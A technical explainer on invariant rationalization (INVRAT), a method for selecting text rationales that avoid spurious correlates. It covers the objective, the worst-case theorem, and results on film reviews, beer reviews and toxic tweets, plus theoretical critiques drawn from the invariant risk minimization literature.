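The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to prediction. It comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which makes a constrained problem unconstrained by adding the constraint to the objective as a penalty. Extra information can't increase entropy, so $H(Y|Z)$ is never below $H(Y|Z,E)$, and the objective only needs to penalize $H(Y|Z)$ for being above it.

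A weak penalty allows some dependence on the environment if it improves prediction. In the example above, the overall sentence's loss is 0.0017 bits lower than the smell sentence's, and its gap is 0.0017 bits, so the smell sentence gives the generator a lower total only when $\lambda$ is about 1 or more. At $\lambda=10$, the totals are 0.469 for smell, 0.473 for palate and 0.484 for overall.

The function $h$ must be convex, must not decrease anywhere, and must increase strictly from zero upwards. Chang and colleagues give two examples, $h(t)=t$ and $h(t)=\max(0,t)$, which machine learning researchers call ReLU. With perfect predictors the choice makes no difference, because the gap is never negative. During training it can be, for instance when the environment-aware predictor has learned more slowly. Under $h(t)=t$ the generator's loss is then

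$$(1+\lambda)\mathcal{L}_i-\lambda\mathcal{L}_e,$$

which the generator can keep lowering by selecting text that the environment-aware predictor handles badly, even though this has nothing to do with invariance. ReLU removes that incentive, since the penalty stays at zero once the environment-agnostic loss is the lower of the two. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) chose it for this reason in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, which applies INVRAT to abusive tweets.

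### Cooperation, opposition and one training step

Chang and colleagues combine these objectives into a minimax game, in which some players minimize a quantity that another maximizes:

$$\min_{g,\,f_i}\;\max_{f_e}\;\mathcal{L}_i(g,f_i)+\lambda\,h\big(\mathcal{L}_i(g,f_i)-\mathcal{L}_e(g,f_e)\big).$$

The generator cooperates with the environment-agnostic predictor because both reduce $\mathcal{L}_i$, which falls when the rationale makes the label easier to predict. The environment-aware predictor works against the generator because it raises the penalty whenever the environment helps it predict the label.

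If the generator selects the overall sentence, the environment-agnostic predictor must use one probability for all favourable comments, about 0.914 in the pooled reviews. The environment-aware predictor can use 0.900 in $e_1$ and 0.926 in $e_2$, which fits better, and the generator is penalised for the resulting gap in loss. If the generator selects the smell sentence, both predictors give 0.900, so there is no gap to penalise.

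One training step with ReLU can run as follows:

```
take a batch of texts X, labels Y and environments E

# improve the predictors
Z      = generator(X) * X
loss_i = cross_entropy(Y, agnostic(Z))
loss_e = cross_entropy(Y, aware(Z, E))
update agnostic to lower loss_i
update aware    to lower loss_e

# improve the generator, leaving the predictors as they are
m      = generator(X)
Z      = m * X
loss_i = cross_entropy(Y, agnostic(Z))
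loss_e = cross_entropy(Y, aware(Z, E))
total  = loss_i + lambda * max(0, loss_i - loss_e) + length_penalty(m)
update generator to lower total
```

The gap is meaningful only if both predictors have mostly adapted to the generator's current selections, so each network may be updated several times in a row before the next one is. Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$, $h$ and the number of updates by performance on validation reviews.

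The environment-aware predictor is needed only during training. Afterward, the generator and the environment-agnostic predictor classify a new review without needing its environment label, as RNP does.

Chuang and colleagues represented each environment by a learned vector, which they added to the word vectors entering the environment-aware predictor. They weighted the gap by 10, sparsity by 1 and continuity by 5. Running three copies of a pretrained language model at once took about nine hours, compared with two for an ordinary classifier. It also led them to use a smaller version of the model than earlier work on the same tweets.

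Arjovsky and colleagues enforce invariance without a second predictor. They multiply the predictor's output by a number fixed at 1 and measure how steeply the loss in each environment would change if that number moved. A nonzero slope means that rescaling the output would improve predictions in that environment, so the predictor isn't optimal there. This takes little computation, but it detects only errors that rescaling could correct. The environment-aware network can adapt to each environment in more complicated ways, so it should detect more violations, provided it trains well.

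Other researchers arrived at similar designs. Lin and colleagues train a separate classifier for each environment and penalize any advantage these have over the shared one. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) has the same three-part structure as INVRAT, but with a general feature extractor in place of the generator. Ahuja and colleagues set up a game in which each environment is a player. Each player adjusts its own classifier to reduce its own loss, but the prediction comes from the average of all the classifiers. They prove that the Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, under a mild condition on the kind of classifier.

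In all these designs, the penalty depends only on differences between environments. If INVRAT's generator selected dashes from negative reviews and commas from positive ones, and the punctuation predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in every environment, the gap would be zero, so invariance does not directly protect against mask correlation.

### Limiting the length of the rationale

The invariance constraint does not keep rationales short, so INVRAT still needs a limit on length. A soft limit adds RNP's sparsity and continuity penalties to the generator's loss. This lets the generator select several passages of varying length, but the experimenter must tune three weights, one for the gap and two for the penalties.

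In the hard version the generator always selects one block of $l$ consecutive words. It computes a score $s_n$ for each position $n$ in the text, and the block begins where the score is highest:

$$n^*=\arg\max_n s_n,\qquad m_n=1\ \text{ if }\ n^*\leq n\leq n^*+l-1,\ \text{ and otherwise }0.$$

To train the generator, Chang and colleagues use a straight-through estimator that takes its gradients from a smooth version of the mask. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\hat{s}_n$ that the block starts at each position, and the smooth mask is the probability that the block covers a given word:

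$$\hat{m}_n=\hat{s}_n+\hat{s}_{n-1}+\dots+\hat{s}_{n-l+1}.$$

In a six-word text, a three-word block can start at any of the first four words. If the probabilities of these starting positions are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hard mask selects words two to four. The smooth mask gives the six words values of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which lets the model learn during training that moving the block slightly to the right might help.

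The hard version makes the search much easier, because a beer review of 145 words has only 126 possible blocks of 20 words, a tiny fraction of its possible masks. But the generator has to select exactly 20 words even if the reviewer describes the smell in five, and it can't combine two separate remarks. Chang and colleagues used the soft version for film reviews and the hard one for beer reviews, where the methods they compared INVRAT with did much worse under soft constraints.

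### The worst-case theorem

Excluding the overall sentence lowers accuracy, because the smell and overall sentences together predict the score better than the smell sentence alone. Chang and colleagues justify this loss with a theorem about what happens when the data change.

Suppose a predictor has learned the label probabilities in the training environments, $P(Y|Z,e_t)$, perfectly. It then faces a test environment $e_a$ where the probabilities may differ. Its loss there is the cross-entropy between the two:

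$$\mathcal{L}_{test}(Z)=H\big(P(Y|Z,e_a);\,P(Y|Z,e_t)\big).$$

Now imagine an adversary who designs the test environment to make this loss as large as possible. The adversary may choose how often the smell sentence is favourable ($\pi_1$), how the overall sentence depends on the smell sentence and the score ($\pi_2$), and how the palate sentence depends on the other two ($\pi_3$). The link from the smell sentence to the score is off limits. Theorem 1 states that $Z=X_1$ achieves

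$$\min_Z\;\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3}\;\mathcal{L}_{test}(Z),$$

where $Z$ can be any subset of the three sentences. No selection has a smaller worst-case loss than the smell sentence alone.

The proof hands the adversary a simple strategy. For any choice of $\pi_1$, let the overall and palate sentences be random, with no connection to the smell sentence or the score. Write $Z_I$ for the invariant part of the selection, which is $X_1$ if the selection includes the smell sentence and empty if it doesn't. Under this strategy,

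$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{test}(Z)&=H\big(P(Y|Z_I,e_a);\,P(Y|Z,e_t)\big)\\
&\geq H(Y|Z_I,e_a)\\
&\geq H(Y|X_1,e_a)\\
&=\mathcal{L}_{test}(X_1).
\end{aligned}$$

The equality in the top line holds because the random sentences carry no information about the score, so the true probabilities depend only on $Z_I$. The second line follows because a cross-entropy is never smaller than the entropy of the true distribution. The third line holds because $Z_I$ is either $X_1$ or nothing, so $X_1$ is at least as informative. The last line holds because the probability of the score given the smell sentence is the same in training and test, so the predictor is exactly right and its loss equals the entropy.

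The loss of the smell sentence doesn't depend on $\pi_2$ or $\pi_3$, so the adversary cannot raise it by changing the other sentences. The loss of any other selection cannot fall when the adversary switches from this simple strategy to the best one. The inequality therefore holds for the worst choice of $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$. Since the argument works for every $\pi_1$, the inequality also holds for the worst $\pi_1$. The proof allows ties, for example with a selection that adds a sentence with no effect on the prediction.

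In the gueuze model, with a predictor trained in $e_1$, the adversary's strategy has this effect on the loss in bits:

| Selection | Test data like the training data | Overall sentence made random |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Smell and overall | 0.26 | 0.83 |

If the adversary made the overall sentence always contradict the score, the loss of a predictor that relied on that sentence alone would rise further, to 3.32 bits.

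The case for invariance depends on which test environments one considers possible. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) state in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* that an invariant feature gives the best worst-case prediction if every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the modified version is the same dog, in the same wind and light, in front of a green screen. If all photographs showed animals in their natural habitat, the background would always help, and a predictor that ignored it would no longer be best.

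For beer reviews, the condition requires a possible set of reviews in which overall comments are unrelated to how the beer smells, which is hard to imagine. In the gueuze model, the predictor that uses both sentences is more accurate than the one that uses smell alone as long as the overall sentence matches at least about 75% of test scores. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for INVRAT if the only goal is to predict ordinary reviews. It is a stronger argument where the spurious text could plausibly stop predicting the label, as a punctuation mark added to the data might.

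The proof also depends on the assumed graph, in which the smell sentence causes the score and the environment affects the score only through that sentence. Chang and colleagues also assume sufficient training data, a predictor that doesn't use the environment, enough flexibility to represent the true probabilities, and training that reaches the global optimum. The experiments on overfitting and interlocking show that generators and predictors easily violate the assumptions about data and training. INVRAT adds a third network to the same process, and Chang and colleagues report that training from several random initializations helped avoid poor local optima.

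Even if all of this holds, the theorem shows only that the smell sentence is a good choice, not that INVRAT will select it. The proof never uses the invariance constraint or any difference between training environments. Whether the constraint leads the generator to the smell sentence depends on what those environments have in common. As Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, every feature that is invariant across all possible environments is also invariant across the training environments, but a feature that is invariant in training may vary elsewhere.

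## What did the experiments with invariant rationalization show?

Chang and colleagues tested INVRAT on film reviews to which they had added a spurious correlate, and on beer reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were strongly correlated. INVRAT avoided the spurious text much better than older methods. However, the researchers chose its settings using validation reviews in which the spurious correlation was weaker or missing, and such reviews are hard to find if nobody knows what the correlate is.

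### A comma or a full stop before each review

The film reviews come from IMDB, a dataset of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews with positive or negative labels. Chang and colleagues divided the training reviews at random into two environments and put either a comma or a full stop in front of each review. In one environment, 90% of the positive reviews began with a comma and 90% of the negative ones with a full stop. In the other, both figures were 70%. (The formula that Chang and colleagues printed in their preprint gives both classes the same share of commas, which would make the marks useless for prediction. The conference version corrects it.)

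The experiment used half of the original test reviews for validation and the other half for testing. In the validation reviews, the marks were unrelated to the label. In the test reviews, the connection was reversed, with rates of 10% and 30% instead of 90% and 70%. A classifier that used only the mark would correctly classify about 80% of the training reviews, 50% of the validation reviews and 20% of the test reviews.

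| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| INVRAT | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |
| Classifier that receives the full text | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% |

INVRAT was about as accurate on the test reviews as on the validation reviews, as expected from a model that ignores the marks. RNP's accuracy dropped by almost seven points from validation to test, and the full-text classifier's dropped by almost five. INVRAT beat the full-text classifier by nine points on the test reviews, so ignoring the marks helped prediction as well as explanation.

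These conditions are close to ideal for INVRAT. Because the split was random, the environments differed systematically only in how often the marks matched the label, and that difference was large enough to produce a clear gap between the two predictors' losses. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work when the correlate's association with the label differs clearly between environments. It does not show whether the other selected words support the rating, because Chang and colleagues did not compare these rationales with human annotations.

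### Beer reviews with correlated aspects

The beer experiment used correlations that already existed in the reviews. Lei and colleagues had filtered the reviews to weaken the correlations between aspects, and Chang and colleagues did the opposite. For each target aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the ratings of the other aspects, leaving out the overall rating. A small error means the other ratings nearly determine the target rating.

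One environment contained reviews from roughly the quarter with the smallest errors, and the other contained reviews from roughly the next quarter. This split assumes that text about the target aspect supports the same prediction in both environments. Each environment had 5,000 reviews, half of them positive. The validation set had another 2,000 reviews, from the half with the largest errors.

The comparison included RNP and 3PLAYER, which Yu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for degeneration. 3PLAYER adds a third network that is trained to predict the label from the words the generator left out, while the generator is trained to make that network fail. This discourages codes, since a generator that selects only a dash leaves all the useful text for the third network. But it also encourages the generator to select every clue to the label, including spurious ones. In the film experiment,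 3PLAYER's generator would have had to select the comma or full stop, so Chang and colleagues did not test 3PLAYER there.

Each method had to select a single block of 10, 20 or 30 words. These are some of the resulting F1 scores against human annotations:

| Aspect | Words selected | RNP | 3PLAYER | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
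| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of aspect and length. The exception was aroma with 10 words, where 3PLAYER was 0.2 points ahead. For appearance, INVRAT led the better of the other two methods by 20 to 39 points, but for aroma it never led by more than seven points.

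RNP did worse than chance on appearance. When it selected 20 words, annotators had marked only 13.5% of them, whereas a random selection would have reached about 18%. On the filtered reviews, Yu and colleagues measured a precision of 86.1% for RNP. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a drop this large fits the argument that the MMI criterion can't distinguish an aspect from its correlates.

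The length limit lowers all the scores. Going by the published precision and recall, annotators marked about 23 words per review for appearance, so even a perfect 10-word rationale would have an F1 of only about 59. INVRAT scored 29 at that length.

The palate results are less consistent. INVRAT's recall fell from 52.8% to 46.9% when the block grew from 20 to 30 words. A longer block containing the same passage would have covered at least as many marked words, so the model trained with 30 words must often have picked a different passage. Chang and colleagues report one result per combination and don't say how much results varied between training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

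### Guessing the aspect from the rationale

Chang and colleagues also showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rationales from another 400 reviews per aspect. Each person saw only the selected words and guessed which aspect they were about. If a model trained to predict the smell rating selects a sentence about taste, the guess should be wrong. People guessed correctly more often from INVRAT's rationales than from those of RNP or 3PLAYER, at all three lengths.

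This test can show that a rationale concerns the right aspect, but not that it supports the rating. In one published example, INVRAT's block for aroma includes the words "as for aroma", so a reader can name the aspect whatever the rest of the block says about the smell.

### Tuning on reviews without the correlation

Chang and colleagues chose the settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ on the gap, that gave INVRAT the highest validation accuracy. In the film experiment, the marks in the validation reviews were uninformative, so a model that relied on them often misclassified those reviews. If the validation reviews had come from the training environments, where the marks matched 80% of the labels, the same procedure could have favoured a model that used the marks.

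RNP still selected the mark 78% of the time when tuned on the same validation reviews, so clean validation data alone doesn't explain INVRAT's result. But INVRAT, unlike RNP, has a setting that controls how strongly the generator avoids unstable text. The film experiment shows that someone with correlate-free reviews can find settings at which INVRAT excludes the correlate. It doesn't show whether someone without such reviews could find them.

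Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, raise this as a general problem for methods that aim to predict well in environments absent from the training data. Choosing settings requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so they regard a method as incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose them. They compared three ways of choosing on images of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue:

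| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Invariant risk minimization, from which INVRAT takes its central idea, clearly beat ordinary training only when the settings were chosen using images from the test environment. Its 3.6-point lead in the middle row is smaller than the 4.2-point standard error of its score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also averaged the results over seven image datasets. With settings chosen on held-out training images, none of 13 specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than one point, and invariant risk minimization was 1.2 points worse.

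The data used for tuning can matter more than the training method. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used two image datasets and two text datasets to measure accuracy on the group of examples each model handled worst, such as toxic comments that mention no identity. With ordinary training, this accuracy averaged 73.5% when they chose settings using group labels in the validation data, and 15.6 points less without those labels. The best method that also used group labels in training reached 80.5%, only seven points more.

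Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, criticize earlier work on image classifiers for validating on data with many examples that break the spurious correlation. They argue that this makes tuning artificially easy and overstates how robust the methods are in practice. When they made such examples scarce in the validation data too, they could no longer choose settings reliably.

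One alternative is to choose the settings that work best on held-out training environments. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried this with ordinary classifiers on reviews of four kinds of product. It lowered accuracy on a new kind of product by 0.34 points compared with standard validation. Zaveri then refined the rule, fixed it in advance, and tested it on 14 new image environments. It made no clear difference there, with an average gain of 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0).

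The objection is weaker for Chang and colleagues' beer experiment, because validation accuracy there did not identify the best rationales. With 20-word rationales for the appearance aspect, 3PLAYER had a validation accuracy of 82.6% and an F1 score of 14, while INVRAT had an accuracy of 81.3% and an F1 score of 53. The correlations between aspects were weaker in the validation reviews, but models could evidently still do well without selecting text about appearance. Tuning for accuracy would not by itself have led INVRAT to the right sentences, so the invariance penalty was probably responsible for much of its success in finding them.

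### Toxic tweets

Chuang and colleagues applied INVRAT to toxic tweet detection, where spurious correlates do harm. A classifier may flag a harmless tweet because it contains a word such as "gay" or "Muslim", or because its author writes in African American English. The tweets and bias categories come from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021). The dataset has about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. Zhou and colleagues listed words that tend to trigger false alarms and sorted them into neutral mentions of minority identities, possibly offensive mentions such as slurs, and swear words unrelated to identity.

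Chuang and colleagues used these categories as environments. One version of INVRAT had an environment for each of the three kinds of word and a fourth for tweets with none of them. The other had four environments based on dialect, which a statistical model estimated from the text. In both versions, they specified the suspected correlates in advance instead of using INVRAT to find them.

They measured bias by the false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic tweets in a category that the model calls toxic. The F1 score in this experiment compares predicted labels with actual ones, not rationales with human marks. The figures are averages over three runs:

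| Measure | Ordinary classifier | INVRAT, word environments | INVRAT, dialect environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tweets | 91.7 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| False positives: neutral identity mentions | 8.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| False positives: possibly offensive identity mentions | 81.0% | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| False positives: swear words | 63.4% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| False positives: African American English | 16.9% | 19.6% | 14.0% |

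The clearest improvement was for neutral identity mentions, where false positives fell by more than half. Deleting all the listed words before training and testing raised the false positive rate for these mentions to 18.3%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that no list can cover every word that carries the bias.

Overall F1 fell by only 0.7 points, but F1 on tweets with neutral identity mentions fell from 90.1 to about 86. False alarms became rarer, so this drop must come from the model missing more toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues attribute it to doubtful labels and the small number of tweets with neutral identity mentions (602 in the test set).

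The figures for possibly offensive identity mentions are based on even less evidence. Zhou and colleagues count 553 such tweets in the test set, but the published false positive rates all differ in steps that suggest only about 14 of them are non-toxic. If so, the fall from 81.0% to 71.4% is a difference of little more than one tweet per run.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from invariance. The version with environments based on dialect reduced false positives from slurs and swear words more than the version with environments based on those words. The word-based version worsened the bias against African American English. Chuang and colleagues did not test a generator without the invariance penalty, so part of the effect could come from hiding most of each tweet from the predictor, which was meant to receive about 20% of the words. They also chose the stopping point in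 training that gave the lowest false positive rate on validation tweets, among those with an F1 within 3% of the best. They describe this rule only for INVRAT, so it may have contributed to the improvement.

Other methods did better on some of the biases. Zhou and colleagues reduced false positives from swear words to 43.7% by training a classifier alongside a simple model that used only those words, but overall F1 fell to 85.6. When they trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier, the false positive rate for African American English was 13.7% and overall F1 was 92.6. Zhou and colleagues used a larger language model than Chuang and colleagues did, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

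Chuang and colleagues published some example rationales but did not measure their quality. In three harmless tweets that the ordinary classifier had flagged, INVRAT skipped words such as "bullshit" and selected "keeps", "blame" and "have". It correctly predicted "non-toxic", but these words do little to explain why the tweets are harmless. In a tweet whose author threatens to beat a former partner, it selected only "beat" and wrongly predicted "non-toxic".

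For tweets that are easy to recognize as harmless, such as one about a shark washed up in a street, the generator tends to select no words, and the predictor outputs "non-toxic". The prediction can then depend only on the selection being empty. This is a mask correlation, which the invariance penalty does not prevent. It may do little damage here, since a tweet counts as non-toxic when nothing in it is toxic.

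## Where do the environments come from, and when does invariance fail?

INVRAT can exclude a piece of text only if the text's relationship with the label differs between environments, so its success depends on how the data is split. In the gueuze example, the environments differed only in how often beers smelled good. That difference was enough to rule out a rationale containing only the overall sentence, but not one that also contained the smell sentence.

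### A spurious sentence that passes the test

Suppose the rationale may contain two sentences, and the smell and overall sentences are both favourable. Each matches the score 90% of the time, so

$$P(Y=1|X_1=1,X_2=1)=\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1}\approx0.988.$$

The share of favourable smell sentences, which is 50% in $e_1$ and 60% in $e_2$, doesn't appear in this formula. If the smell sentence is favourable and the overall sentence unfavourable, the probability is 0.5 in both environments. The pair therefore satisfies the invariance constraint. It leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the score, compared with 0.47 for the smell sentence alone, so the pair does better on INVRAT's criterion. Raising the weight $\lambda$ doesn't change this, because the gap it multiplies is exactly zero.

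The smell and palate sentences together also pass, with 0.39 bits of uncertainty. Every selection that includes the smell sentence passes, because the environment affects the review only through that sentence, and every other selection fails. The constraint therefore forces the rationale to include the smell sentence but doesn't exclude any other sentence.

Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand of beer as an environment. They argue that some brands look better and others taste better, and that this variation is enough to expose the palate and overall sentences as spurious. But it exposes them only in rationales that leave out the smell sentence. Under their worst-case theorem, the smell sentence alone is preferable because a future environment might change how the overall sentence relates to the score. If the training environments show no such change, the invariance constraint does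 not rule out the overall sentence.

A length limit can still exclude it. In the gueuze review, a 23-word sentence about the palate separates the smell sentence from the overall sentence, so a single block of 20 words can't include parts of both. But under a soft limit, the generator can select a few words from each.

How serious this is depends on the causal graph. In Liu and colleagues' version, comments on smell and taste are related only through the brand's reputation. Once the smell comment is known, the taste comment adds no information about the smell score, and a length penalty is enough to remove it. The problem arises with text that is an effect of the label, such as a closing verdict that the reviewer writes with the score in mind.

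To exclude such text, the environments must also differ in how that text depends on the label. The table shows results for the gueuze model when the overall sentence matches the score at different rates in two equally large environments and half of all scores are positive. The smell sentence alone has a loss of 0.469 bits throughout. The last column gives roughly how many reviews a standard statistical test would need to detect the gap 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

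| Match rates of the overall sentence | Loss of smell and overall together | Gap | $\lambda$ above which smell alone wins | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 0.258 | 0 | none | none suffices |
| 80% and 75% | 0.383 | 0.0012 | 75 | 7,400 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.364 | 0.0225 | 4.7 | 400 |

The film experiment used the rates in the bottom row for its commas and full stops, which helps explain why INVRAT avoided this punctuation so well. Chuang and colleagues' weight of 10 would be enough for the bottom row but far too low for the middle one.

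If only the frequency of good smells varies, even the easier task of excluding the overall sentence on its own would require about 4,100 reviews for the same test to detect the gap of 0.0017 bits. Chang and colleagues had 10,000 training reviews per aspect, but real sentences are harder to use than binary variables. The predictors have to learn from the words whether a comment is favourable, and they can also fit chance differences between the environments.

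### What the beer partition assumes

Chang and colleagues sorted the beer reviews into environments by how well the ratings of the other aspects predicted the target rating, not by brand. This requires those ratings for every training review. They still contrast INVRAT with methods that assume a known bias, and write that it can exclude unwanted features without advance knowledge of the pattern.

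None of the experiments tests this claim. In the film reviews, Chang and colleagues inserted the correlate themselves and chose how its frequency differed between environments. For the beer reviews, they built the environments from the ratings of the aspects they wanted the generator to avoid. Chuang and colleagues also specified the suspected correlates in advance.

A weaker claim does hold for the beer experiment. The experimenters had to know what the spurious text was likely to be about, but they didn't have to list words about palate or mark the sentences that contained them. Using brands as environments would have been a better test, since the experimenters could have chosen them without a particular correlate in mind.

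Liu and colleagues object that methods of this kind need strong prior knowledge, such as extra labels for the non-causal features, and can handle only a limited set of features chosen in advance. This objection fits the experiments but overstates the method's limits. A brand label isn't tied to any particular spurious feature, and it could expose several at once if their relationships with the score all differed between brands.

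The beer partition also conflicts with INVRAT's assumption that the environment affects the rating only through the text, because it uses a prediction error that depends on the rating itself. Sorting reviews this way can make the correct text's relationship to the rating seem to vary across environments.

Liu and colleagues' model of smell and taste shows how. In it, the smell score matches the smell comment with probability 0.9, and the taste comment matches the smell comment with probability 0.82. Suppose the taste rating always matches the taste comment, and someone separates the reviews in which the smell and taste ratings agree from those in which they disagree. The probability of a positive smell score, given a favourable smell comment, is then

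$$\frac{0.9\times0.82}{0.9\times0.82+0.1\times0.18}\approx0.976$$

where the ratings agree, and

$$\frac{0.9\times0.18}{0.9\times0.18+0.1\times0.82}\approx0.664$$

where they disagree. The smell comment fails the invariance test although it is the only direct cause of the score.

Chang and colleagues' training environments were neighbouring bands, both with fairly high agreement, so the distortion was probably much smaller. INVRAT's good F1 scores also suggest that the distortion did limited harm. In the gueuze model, splitting the data by whether the overall sentence agrees with the score does no harm, because the smell sentence still matches the score 90% of the time in both groups. Whether such a split is safe therefore depends on why the aspects are correlated, which we can't tell from the ratings alone.

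### Which theoretical objections apply to INVRAT?

Several theoretical results show how invariant risk minimization can fail. Some concern the idea of invariance and so apply to INVRAT too, while others concern only the gradient penalty in its best-known version.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while the averages of others, given the label, vary between environments. They prove that, for linear feature extractors, the method recovers only the invariant features if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, a solution that relies partly on varying features can satisfy the invariance constraint and have a lower loss than one that uses only invariant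 features.

With too few environments, a combination of spurious features can look invariant even when each feature alone does not. Suppose two spurious features are equally noisy. In positive reviews they average 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. In negative reviews the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature's relationship with the label changes between environments, but their sum looks invariant because it averages 4 in positive reviews and -4 in negative reviews in both. A third environment with averages of 2 and 5 in positive reviews would expose the sum as spurious, because it would then average 7. Real text contains far more than two possible spurious features, and Chang and colleagues used two environments.

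INVRAT is partly protected because it selects words and can't pass on their sum. If the rationale contains both features, the environment-aware predictor can weight them differently in each environment and achieve a lower loss than the environment-agnostic predictor. This protection fails if the generator computes the sum itself and encodes the result in its choice of words. A feature correlation could then pass the invariance test as a mask correlation.

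For non-linear feature extractors, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on almost all training examples, but also uses varying features on the rest. The penalty is tiny because the rest are so few. In a sufficiently different environment, however, the predictor uses varying features on nearly all examples, so it behaves like an ordinary classifier and can be wrong almost every time if the spurious correlations reverse.

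The same construction is possible in INVRAT. A flexible generator could select the smell sentence in reviews that resemble the training data and the overall sentence in all others, and this would not show up in either training loss. The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training tends to produce it.

The gradient penalty has a weakness of its own, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, demonstrate with two clues. One matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. The other matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, as in the middle row of the table above. True invariance allows a predictor to use only the stable clue. The gradient penalty checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, and it accepts a predictor that uses both. In a test environment where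 the unstable clue matched the label only 10% of the time, the squared-error losses were:

| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Truly invariant | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty, strictly enforced | 0.38 |
| Constant prediction of zero | 0.50 |

The penalty made the predictor rely more on the unstable clue than ordinary training did. More environments of the same kind wouldn't help if the unstable clue matched the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. In experiments with coloured digits, networks trained with the penalty did about as well as those trained without it.

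INVRAT avoids this failure in principle, because its environment-aware predictor can learn how reliable the unstable clue is in each environment. But the gap is so small that it must be weighted by about 75 to exclude the clue. At that weight, the gap of roughly 0.003 bits that arises by chance in a batch of 500 reviews adds about 0.22 bits to the loss, more than twice the 0.086 bits of information that the unstable clue provides.

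Kamath and colleagues found that strict invariance can also fail because of sampling noise. They imitated a finite sample by shifting the match rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. The strict gradient condition then selected a predictor that ignored its input. INVRAT's softer penalty tolerates small differences, but setting $\lambda$ high enough to detect weak correlates reduces that tolerance.

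Another of their examples applies fully to INVRAT. Two features each give the same label probabilities in every environment, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The first feature has the same average loss everywhere. The second feature's loss varies because invariance fixes what a feature's value implies about the label, but not how often the feature takes its informative values. If the second feature's loss happens to be lower in the training environments, training selects that feature, even though it does worse elsewhere.

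### Inferring the environments

When suitable environments are unavailable, researchers can infer them from the data. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) first train an ordinary classifier. They then split the training examples into two environments so that this classifier violates invariance as much as possible, and train a new model using those environments. On photographs of birds, where waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, the inferred environments largely separated the usual combinations from the unusual ones. Accuracy on the worst group improved by 18% compared with ordinary training.

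They prove that if a classifier uses only a spurious feature, the most revealing split separates the examples in which that feature agrees with the label from those in which it doesn't. In the gueuze model, such a split would make the gap 0.258 bits for the smell and overall sentences, because the overall sentence and the environment together reveal the score. A weight of about 0.8 would then be enough to exclude the overall sentence.

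But this split requires knowledge of the spurious feature, or a classifier that relies on it. Lin and colleagues used their two versions of the digit images to test a classifier that relies on the stable feature instead. When colour was spurious, the inferred environments gave 67.2% test accuracy, about as good as invariant risk minimization with the true environments. When colour was stable and shape was spurious, accuracy fell to 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. In both cases, the method treated the classifier's preferred feature as spurious.

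The same could happen with rationales. On the filtered beer reviews, RNP mostly selected the right text, so environments designed to make RNP's selections look unstable could lead INVRAT to select other text.

Inferred environments can also be useless to INVRAT. Creager and colleagues note that one way to maximize the violation is to put all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other. The environment then determines the label, so the environment-aware loss falls to zero for any rationale. The generator's objective becomes $(1+\lambda)\mathcal{L}_i$, which gives the same ranking of rationales as the MMI criterion.

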